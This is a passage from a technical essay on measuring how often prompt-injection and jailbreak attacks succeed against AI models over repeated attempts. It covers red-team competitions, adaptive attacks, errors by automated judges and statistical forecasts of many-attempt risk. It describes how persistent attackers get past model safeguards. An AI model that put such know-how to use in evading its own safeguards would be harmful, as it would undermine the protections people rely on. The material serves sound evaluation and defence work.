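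A browser test in the same card has more scenarios and shows the same clustering. The test made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, using attacks from professional red-teamers, and 3.7% of the attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 31% of the environments, but this happened in only 11 of them (8.5%). Within those 11, roughly four in ten attempts succeeded.

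A scenario that no attack has broken may still be unsafe. After 200 failures in a row, a per-attempt success rate p of 1.5% is just about ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level, but a p of 0.3% is quite possible. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Clustering also affects how effective a safeguard looks. Additional safeguards cut the single-attempt success rate against Opus 4.6 from 17.8% to 9.7%, a 46% reduction, but they cut the 200-attempt rate from 78.6% to 57.1%, a 27% reduction. An attacker with many attempts succeeds whether a scenario takes five tries or ten, so a safeguard helps against such an attacker only if it lowers the success rate enough that the attacker is likely to run out of attempts first.

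The single-attempt and 200-attempt success rates can move in opposite directions. In the Opus 4.5 card, safeguards reduced the single-attempt rate against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%, while the 200-attempt rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The rise is probably chance, because the percentages correspond to 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, the number that Anthropic gives for this test in later cards. Out of the same 14, the results for Opus 4.6 correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios. If the 14 scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter, the Wilson intervals for those two results run from about 52% to 92% and from 33% to 79%. Narrowing these intervals would take more scenarios, because more attempts in each scenario would do little.

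### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

These tests mostly used software attackers or recorded attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which Gray Swan invited the public to attack 13 leading models for prize money. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants broke every model at least once.

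CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers broke every model, and presents this as a sign of how persistent the problem is. With this many attempts, it would have been very surprising if any model had held out. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, and a 0.5% success rate means around 60 of them succeeded. For a model to have an even chance of withstanding 12,000 independent attempts, the attack success rate would have to be about one in 17,000. The 17-fold difference between the best and worst models, which CAISI also stresses, is therefore much more informative than the fact that every model was broken.

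The successes clustered here too. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If the attempts on Opus 4.5 had been spread evenly across the scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken it in about 30. But participants chose their own targets, so some of the unbroken scenarios may have had fewer attempts.

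An attempt in this competition was a single exchange in which a participant tried an attack and saw the agent's reply. Participants then decided whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. The per-attempt rate is the right one if every try counts against the attacker, while the per-submission rate reflects how well participants could recognise a promising result. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, so resending the same text to the same model in the same scenario did not count as a new attempt.

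In most scenarios, the judges counted an attempt as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave a final reply that didn't reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about half of those. Counting every harmful action as a success would therefore roughly double the reported per-attempt attack success rate.

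In other ways the test favoured the attackers. They could see the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action to aim for, information that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. That is reasonable for attackers who know less than the participants did, but a better-funded team with more time than the contest's three weeks could do better.

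### Attackers who learn between attempts

So far the formula's estimates have been too high. They can also be far too low, because the formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

CAISI's study has the clearest example. The strongest attack already in its test suite succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The team developed the attacks on one set of tasks and tested them on another, so the increase didn't come from tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces they weren't designed for.

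The new attack raised the per-attempt success rate, p, from 11% to 81%. No formula applied to the 11% would have predicted this, because the old rate contained no information about how far p could move. The pass@k formula does give 80% at an 11% rate, but that is for 14 attempts, not one. With two independent attempts at the new rate, the attack would succeed 96% of the time.

If the success rate changes from attempt to attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts becomes

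1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

where p₁ is the rate on the first attempt, p₂ is the rate on the second if the first has failed, and so on. Suppose an attacker starts at 1% and gains one percentage point from each failure, reaching 10% on the tenth attempt. The chance of at least one success is then 43%. The ordinary formula with p = 1% gives 9.6%.

Attackers can also learn from each other. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried the attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 on the other models, where the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. During the competition, no model's overall success rate was above 8.5%. One family of nearly identical attacks worked against nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, including the four from a trial round. Someone who obtains such an attack starts with a much higher p than someone who has to invent one, so a low success rate among newcomers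 is poor evidence about an attacker who has read the published attacks.

The same thing happens within a single model. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first worked against, at least about half succeeded again. At 0.5% per attempt, a first success against Opus 4.5 takes about 200 attempts on average, but repeating it may take only two. The attacker's success rate per attempt rises a hundredfold after the first success because the attacker now knows which attack to use.

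Yet the competition's overall results show little sign that participants learned. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A few curves steepened for a while, which Dziemian and colleagues attribute to participants finding an effective strategy and reusing it. The totals combine people who started at different times and moved between models, so newcomers' failures could easily have hidden the progress of those who stayed. Steady growth in the total is also consistent with the clustering, because the total includes repeated successes in scenarios that someone had already broken.

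Learning and heterogeneity have opposite effects on the observed success rate. As attempts go on, the scenarios where the attack has not yet succeeded are increasingly the hard ones, which lowers the rate, while the attacker gets better, which raises it. If the two effects happen to balance, the results will match the simple formula even though both of its assumptions are false. A match at one value of k therefore doesn't guarantee a match at a larger one.

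An adaptive attacker's average over all attempts is particularly hard to interpret. If Shade fails 100 times in a scenario, finds something that works, and then succeeds on half of its remaining 100 attempts, its per-attempt rate is 25%. From that rate, a reader would expect a break within the first few tries, but the first one came only after 100 failures. The 25% averages the periods before and after the discovery, so it isn't the value of p in either one.

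"Adaptive" can also refer to learning before the test. For the Opus 5 coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, then used it against Opus 5. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and they risk detection with each attempt. This is true of attempts on a live system, but an attacker can often build a similar agent and practise on it privately, where failures have little consequence and nobody is watching. The attacker may then make only one attempt on the real target, and the relevant p is the success rate after practice.

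To separate these effects, evaluators need to record the order of attempts and publish the share of scenarios broken within one, ten, a hundred or more attempts, along with what the attacker knew at the start. They should calculate the single-attempt success rate from first attempts only. They can then measure the effect of practice by letting one attacker prepare on separate scenarios and comparing its first-attempt success rate with that of an attacker who had no preparation.

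## A study that compared 392 tries with one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on Llama 2-13B, a chat model from Meta. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, while an older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), succeeded on 31%. They concluded that theirs was more effective. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) that Generation Exploitation kept the best of 392 outputs per request, while GCG had only one.

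The 392 outputs came from 49 sampling settings, with eight from each. A scoring model picked the most promising output, and a judge then decided whether it was a success. For GCG, the researchers revised each prompt over 500 steps and sampled a single output from the final version.

The extra attempts could explain the whole difference. If each output has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. A constant success rate of 0.56% per output would produce the reported 89%. With 392 outputs per request, GCG's rate could have been anywhere from 31% to almost 100%, depending on how much p varies between requests. The published figures therefore can't show which method is better with either one attempt or 392.

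Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. Testing more patients would make both numbers more precise without making them comparable. They suggest a fairer test that counts GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate prompts works.

Studies can use the same name for different measures. In some jailbreak studies, "Top-1" is the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks worked. In another, it is the success rate of the single best attack across all requests. If two attacks each work on a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

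### Giving both sides the same number of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the original 100 requests, taking 49 outputs per request at each setting. This let them separate the effect of the setting from the effect of many attempts. They also added two temperatures above the original maximum.

On Llama 2-13B, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as sampling became more random. On the smaller Llama 2-7B, the single-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so it does not stay nearly constant on every model.

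The average can stay flat while the best-of-49 rate rises because p varies between requests, and random sampling changes how it varies. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% with either one attempt or 49. At a higher temperature, suppose the 20 easy requests succeed 92% of the time and the other 80 succeed 2% of the time. The single-attempt average is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 70%. In the replication, success also became less likely for many requests, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

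Chouldechova and colleagues then asked how much a jailbreak adds to repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request, but had sent the plain requests only once. The new study sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing 83% with 88% directly because the two studies used different judges, though they expect the judges to agree on most outputs.

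Many of the 160 requests were also fairly harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. The 83% is therefore better evidence about how to compare jailbreaks than about how dangerous Llama 2 is.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a matched baseline for this reason. If an attack gets five attempts per request, the evaluator should test the plain request with five attempts as well as with one. Even then, the amount of computation may differ, because some attacks need a lot more of it to prepare each prompt.

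### Choosing which output to use

A best-of-392 rate counts a request as a success if a good output exists and the evaluator's procedure finds it. A real actor would also have to find it. In Huang and colleagues' study, the scoring model chose the output. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the final judge choose instead, the success rate rose only modestly, so the scoring model was already finding most of what the judge would accept. But Huang and colleagues had trained the scoring model and the judge in the same way on similar data, so the two probably share mistakes, and their agreement is weak evidence that a person with a real goal could pick the right output.

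How hard this is depends on the goal. A program can immediately test whether a piece of code or a login works. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes perfect checkers, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs, from imperfect ones that sometimes accept wrong answers, such as unit tests and model judges.

Checking a laboratory protocol can take weeks. In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. An actor who needed eight weeks to test one protocol could test only about six a year, no matter how many a model could write.

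Most actors will have some way of checking outputs that is quick but imperfect. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of true successes that the checker accepts, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it accepts. An output is then both a true success and accepted with probability a = TPR·p. The checker accepts an output of either kind with probability s = a + FPR·(1 − p). Suppose the actor generates k outputs and uses one of the accepted ones, chosen at random. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the actor succeeds with probability

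(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The first factor is the checker's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are true successes. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one output. As k grows, the second factor approaches 1 but the precision stays the same, so the actor's chance of success can't exceed the precision. The table shows the effect for p = 5%.

| How the actor chooses | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Ceiling |
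|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Checker with TPR 90%, FPR 1% | 4.5% | 35.4% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Checker with TPR 90%, FPR 10% | 4.5% | 25.0% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Picks at random | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

When an actor gets one attempt, an imperfect checker can only lower its success rate, because the checker rejects some good outputs and the actor has no others to use. Iyengar found that a coding agent's success rate on one attempt fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a model judge filtered its work.

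With many attempts, false positives matter far more than missed successes. An actor whose checker misses half the true successes can compensate by making about twice as many attempts, but more attempts can't compensate for a checker that accepts too many failures. Precision exceeds one half only if the FPR is roughly below p. If an attack works 0.1% of the time and the checker has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the ceiling is about 8%, even though 1,000 attempts would contain at least one true success 63% of the time.

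The gap can be just as wide in practice. Iyengar reports that a small Llama 3 model, given enough attempts, produced at least one correct answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems. The answer it gave most often was correct only about 43% of the time.

If using a bad output is harmful, the actor may do best to stop early. Stroebl and colleagues studied this on HumanEval by subtracting a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and on the hard ones that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

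The ceiling disappears if the actor can test accepted outputs one after another until one works. With the worse of the two checkers in the table, about 32% of accepted outputs are true successes, so the actor would have to test about three on average, compared with 20 without a checker. At eight weeks per test, that is about six months instead of three years. A poor checker can therefore help a patient actor a great deal, and evaluators who model such an actor should state how many outputs the actor can test.

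### How a judge's mistakes add up

The evaluator also relies on an imperfect checker, the judge. For one attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues give the average reported success rate as

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, and TPR and FPR are now the judge's. In their example, attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each system's outputs. The reported rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge is stricter with one system than with the other. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair, and the researchers want evaluators to report a judge's error rates separately for each system and attack.

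For a strong safeguard, the second term dominates. If α is 0.1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 1%, the reported rate is about 1.1%, or eleven times the true rate.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If every attempt fails and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is the pass@k formula with the FPR in place of p. With an FPR of 0.1%, the judge will record at least one false success in 9.5% of runs of 100 attempts. A perfect judge would record successes at the same rate for an attack that works 0.1% of the time, so the success rate alone can't distinguish a safeguard that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand attempts.

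Current judges make far more mistakes than that. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six jailbreak judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best judge had an FPR of 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. Even at 3.9%, independent mistakes would produce at least one spurious success in 33% of runs of ten attempts and 98% of runs of a hundred.

The real figures may be lower. The set with the 3.9% rate left out refusals, which are easier to judge, and a model with strong safeguards will mostly refuse. A judge's mistakes also tend to cluster on particular requests, so they affect fewer requests. But an evaluator who assumes an FPR of 0.1% needs evidence for it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher requires the judge to make no mistakes on about 3,000 labelled failures, and that set contained only 257.

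Judge errors can also change how attacks rank. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled more than 6,000 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

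The paper's main claim is that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip. That claim applies to outputs that are hard to judge, because a first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. Judges would be more accurate across all of a model's outputs. But an attack success rate counts flagged outputs as successes, so mistakes on those outputs inflate it.

### Three judges, three rankings

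In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with 100 repeats of each plain request, the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. It was 50% with the judge built on Qwen3, as reported earlier, 80% with a trained classifier, and 100% with keyword matching. Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, including incoherent text, and every request had at least one such reply among its 100.

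In their main benchmark of eight attacks and three models, one family of attacks ranked first under keyword matching, at 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 judge, at 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of its outputs from one model, they found that 31 restated the request instead of answering it. The judges don't differ in a consistent direction, so no simple correction would make them agree. Another attack scored zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge.

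Part of the disagreement may come from how each procedure chose among several outputs. Keyword matching required only one output to pass, the classifier judged one output chosen by a separate scorer, and the Qwen3 judge scored every output and kept the highest score. Two of the attacks also used Qwen3 to write or select prompts, which could have given them an advantage when the same model judged the results. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate final judge where possible.

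### Checking flagged successes again

False positives are often easy to remove, because the evaluator only has to check the outputs that the judge flagged. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, every attempt fails, and the judge has an FPR of 0.1%. The judge will flag about ten of the 10,000 outputs, which is few enough for a person to read them all.

A second automatic judge can do the same job if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. If the second judge accepts 5% of failures, the two together accept only 0.005%, and the chance of a spurious success in 100 attempts falls from 9.5% to 0.5%. If it instead accepts half of the failures that the first judge wrongly accepted, the chance falls only to 4.9%.

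Shared mistakes are common. Iyengar tested eight model judges on wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one slightly increased the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests that nearly all its judges got wrong. A second judge therefore needs to be tested on the cases the first one got wrong.

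The effect of rechecking also depends on when the test stops. To save money, many tests stop work on a request as soon as the judge flags a success. This doesn't change the measured share of requests with at least one success if the judge is perfect, but it can raise or lower that share if the judge makes mistakes. The table assumes that an attack works 1% of the time, that the evaluator allows 100 attempts, that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and that human reviewers make no mistakes.

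| Procedure | Reported success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 63% |
| Stop at the first flagged output, no review | 85% |
| Stop at the first flagged output, then review it | 41% |
| Review each flagged output and continue until one is confirmed | 60% |

Reviewing only the first flagged output gives too low a figure because a false alarm ends the run and leaves the remaining attempts unused. Continuing until a reviewer confirms a success nearly fixes this and takes fewer than two reviews per request on average. The remaining shortfall comes from successes that the judge didn't flag, which reviewers therefore never see.

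*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. In the example above, a flagged output is a true success 48% of the time, so three would include at least one true success 86% of the time if the judge's mistakes were independent. If the judge keeps misreading the same kind of answer, the extra flagged outputs do little to raise the chance above 48%.

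Stopping early also makes it harder to compare judges later. If one judge's verdict ends a run, a second judge can score only the outputs produced up to that point, even though it might have counted a later attempt as a success. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to compare judges on the same saved responses and plot success rates against the number of attempts. Evaluators who have fixed the main k in advance can still run every attempt and save the outputs in order. They can then use the same data to calculate the success rate at any smaller k and compare it with a study that allowed fewer attempts.

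## Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

An evaluator can perhaps run 100 trials on each task, while an automated attacker may have thousands of attempts. The unbiased estimator from HumanEval works only when the number of trials, n, is at least the number of attempts, k, so the evaluator has to forecast the risk beyond 100 attempts.

Neither shortcut described earlier is accurate enough. Applying 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average rate predicts too many successes, and applying it to each task's own observed rate predicts too few. If a model has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, it fails all 100 trials about 90% of the time. The second shortcut then forecasts a zero chance of success in 1,000 attempts, when the true chance is 63%.

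### Why the average improves so slowly

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a range of models. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. The share of problems solved within k attempts, c, often followed the curve log c ≈ a·k^b, where a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, once most problems are solved, the unsolved share falls as a power of k, so every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor. The fit was not always good and was worst on a set of formal proofs.

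A power law is surprising here because the chance that all k attempts fail on any single task is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, so doubling the attempts squares it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential decline on individual tasks, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. The power law appears only in the average across tasks, and it comes from the way p varies between them.

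Suppose half of the tasks have p = 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on.

| Attempts | Unsolved among tasks with p = 1% | Unsolved among all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | almost none | 8% |

After k attempts, most tasks with p well above 1/k have been solved at least once, and most tasks with p well below 1/k have not. Ten times as many attempts therefore solve roughly one more group, and since each group is half the size of the last, the unsolved share halves. This share follows a power law in k with exponent −0.3, although within each group it falls exponentially.

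Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, in general, if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1), the unsolved share falls like k^(−b) for large k, and that the converse holds under mild conditions. This also explains why jailbreak success against Llama 3 8B was an exception, rising faster than any power law. The attack had broken every request within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

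A forecast for large k therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, where 100 trials produce few successes or none.

### The beta-binomial forecast, step by step

The beta-binomial model assumes that each task's per-attempt success rate p comes from a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1)·(1 − p)^(β − 1), and its mean is α/(α + β). The parameter α controls the shape near p = 0, and a small α puts many tasks there.

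The evaluator first fits α and β to the success counts. For given values of α and β, the probability of c successes in n trials on a randomly chosen task is

C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which scales the density so that its total probability is 1. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all tasks and has a computer search for the α and β that make the product largest. A task with no successes now counts as evidence that its p is small, and the model does not have to treat it as zero.

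To get from the fit to a forecast, pick a task at random and attempt it. The first attempt fails with probability β/(α + β). That failure is evidence that the task is hard, and by Bayes' rule it changes the distribution of p from Beta(α, β) to Beta(α, β + 1). The second attempt then fails with probability (β + 1)/(α + β + 1), and each further failure adds another 1 to β. The chance that all k attempts fail is therefore

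β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives this product along with its counterpart for pass^k, which has α in place of β in each numerator.

For large i, the factor (β + i)/(α + β + i) is close to 1 − α/i. The logarithm of the whole product is then roughly −α times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, and that sum grows like the natural logarithm of k. So the product falls like k^(−α). With the constant included, and with N for the number of attempts,

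ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions: Γ(4) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the mean p is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. Γ(4.4) is about 10.14 and Γ(4) is 6, so the constant is 10.14/6 = 1.69. At 100 attempts, N^(−0.4) is 0.158, so 26.8% of tasks remain unbroken and the ASR is 73.2%.

| Attempts | Exact product | Approximation | Simple formula on the mean p |
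|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | below zero | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 89.3% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 95.8% | over 99.99% |

The approximation is useless at one attempt and poor at ten, but very good from 100 upwards. Replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 removes most of the error at small N, and in this example it gives the right answer at ten attempts.

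The simple formula fails because p is below 1% for about 30% of the tasks in this distribution, and below 0.1% for 12%. Every tenfold increase in attempts removes about 60% of the remaining failures, so an attacker needs many more attempts to succeed at the last few tasks.

### A test on 159 harmful requests

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this formula into a forecasting method called SABER. The version they prefer starts from the success rate already measured at n attempts and uses the fit only for α:

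predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the worked example, 26.8% of tasks are unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying this by (100/1,000)^0.4, or 0.398, gives 10.7% unbroken after 1,000 attempts, so the forecast is again 89.3%. Anchoring helps because it removes β from the calculation and starts the forecast at a measured value, even if the Beta distribution describes the tasks badly.

For the test, Feng and colleagues used all 12 combinations of three jailbreak methods, two target models and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, then predicted ASR@1000 using only 100 attempts per request. Their baseline applied the simple formula to each request's observed rate. The table gives four of the 12 results.

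| Attack, target and judge | Measured ASR@1000 | Baseline | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, trained classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini, trained classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini, model judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text augmentation, Llama 3.1 8B, model judge | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

Over all 12, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points and the baseline's was 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12 individual errors average to 1.66, as its abstract has it.)

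This is a good result, but the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that any request that survived the first 100 attempts will never be broken. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test. An error in percentage points can also look smaller than it is when the success rate is near 100%. In the third row of the table, SABER predicted that 17.5% of requests would remain unbroken, but the true figure was 11.4%, so its prediction was too high by about half.

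The choice of judge affected the measured result more than forecasting error did, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the forecast. For text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B, the measured ASR@1000 was 97.6% with the trained classifier and 88.0% with the model judge.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether a Beta distribution fits the success counts. The distribution passed their statistical tests in nine of the 12 cases, was marginal in one and failed in two. The marginal case had the largest forecasting error, 6.05 points, but the two failures had errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points.

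The fitted parameters help explain why one attack method can overtake another as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by the trained classifier, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on one attempt, but text augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts. ADV-LLM has a fitted mean p of about 27% and a fitted α of 0.16, while text augmentation has a mean p of about 15% and an α of 0.37. Ten times as many attempts therefore remove about 31% of ADV-LLM's remaining failures and 57% of text augmentation's. At 1,000 attempts, text augmentation's success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. An evaluator who tested each request once and kept only the attack with the higher success rate would have picked the less effective one for an attacker who can make many attempts.

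The formula can also give the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate. With 200 trials per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack would need 466 attempts to break 95% of requests, and it needed 484. In two other cases, they predicted 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 320 and 223. In explaining this calculation, they write that a small α means risk grows rapidly with more attempts, but their equation implies the opposite. If an attack has broken 73.2% of requests after 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 6,600 attempts when α is 0.4 and about 800 when it is 0.8.

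### Spending trials on the hardest tasks

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared forecasting methods on mathematics, programming and jailbreak data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. They gave each method an average of between about one and a hundred of these attempts per problem and used it to predict the success rate at up to 1,000 attempts.

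The most common method, fitting a straight line to the measured curve on logarithmic axes, did worst. It often predicted success rates above 100%, which Kazdan and colleagues capped at 100% before scoring. In their regression, the success rate itself is a power of k that can grow without limit as k increases. The formula that Brown and colleagues used can't exceed 100% as long as a is negative, so not every power-law fit has this problem.

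Their other objections are more general. The estimates at different values of k come from the same trials and differ in precision, whereas ordinary regression assumes they are independent and equally precise. The early part of a curve can also be misleading. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1, which gives 90% after one attempt and 16% after ten. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes predicts that 0.5% will be unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 5.1%, almost all of it from the second term, which contributed little at the start.

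Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a beta-binomial model, which came closest to the measured values across their datasets. They also allocated trials differently, giving each new trial to the task with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest trials. After its first success, a task gets no more trials until every other task has had a success.

Knowing whether an easy task has a per-attempt success rate p of 25% or 75% adds nothing to a forecast for 1,000 attempts, so there is little reason to run many trials on it. For a simple estimator that uses each task's observed rate, Kazdan and colleagues show that the best number of trials for a task is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1), where k is the number of attempts being forecast. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.05% when k is 1,000. A task with that rate should get about 3,000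 times as many trials as a task with a rate of 1%. Nobody knows the rates in advance, so the rule of choosing the task with the fewest successes is a practical substitute.

The rule's benefit depends on the mix of tasks. In simulations, it helped most when there were a few very hard tasks among many easy ones, because it could move trials from the easy tasks to the hard ones. When most tasks were hard, it helped little or not at all. On the real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate the benefit of the rule from that of the better model.

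The rule helps little in most tests of strong safeguards. In the Opus 5 computer-use test, only one of the 14 scenarios was broken, and moving all 200 of its trials to the other 13 would have given them about 15 more each, which is hardly worth the trouble. Using the rule also leaves the scenarios with unequal numbers of trials. The beta-binomial fit can handle this, but the plain average over all trials will make the system look harder to break than it is.

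With a fixed number of trials, evaluators also have to choose between more tasks and more trials per task. Feng and colleagues calculated that, with 10,000 trials in total and the α and β of the worked example, about ten trials on each of 1,000 requests give the most precise estimate of α. In their data the division made little difference. The average error was 2.27 points with 40 requests and 200 trials each, and 2.15 points with 159 requests and 50 trials each. The calculation assumes that the Beta distribution is the right one. If it isn't, there is a serious argument for more trials per task.

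### What more tasks cannot reveal

Suppose an evaluator runs one trial on each of a million tasks and half of the trials succeed. If every task has p = 50%, pass@2 is 75%. If half the tasks always succeed and half always fail, pass@2 is 50%. One trial per task cannot distinguish these cases, however many tasks the evaluator adds, but a second trial on each task would.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that this happens for any number of trials per task. With n trials on each randomly drawn task, the success counts determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. For any k above n, two distributions of p can produce identical counts but different values of pass@k. A fitted Beta gives a single answer because it fills in the missing information by assuming the distribution's shape.

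Singh and Singh used the 10,000 attempts per problem recorded in Brown and colleagues' study to work out what an evaluator could have concluded from fewer trials. Llama 3 8B left 6.7% of a set of mathematics problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 16 trials per problem and an unlimited supply of similar problems, the evaluator could have concluded only that the figure was between 0.09% and 16.8%. With 64 trials, the range would have narrowed to between 6.6% and 6.8%. That is encouraging for anyone with 100 trials per task, but it ignores sampling error, which would leave much more doubt on a real benchmark with 128 problems.

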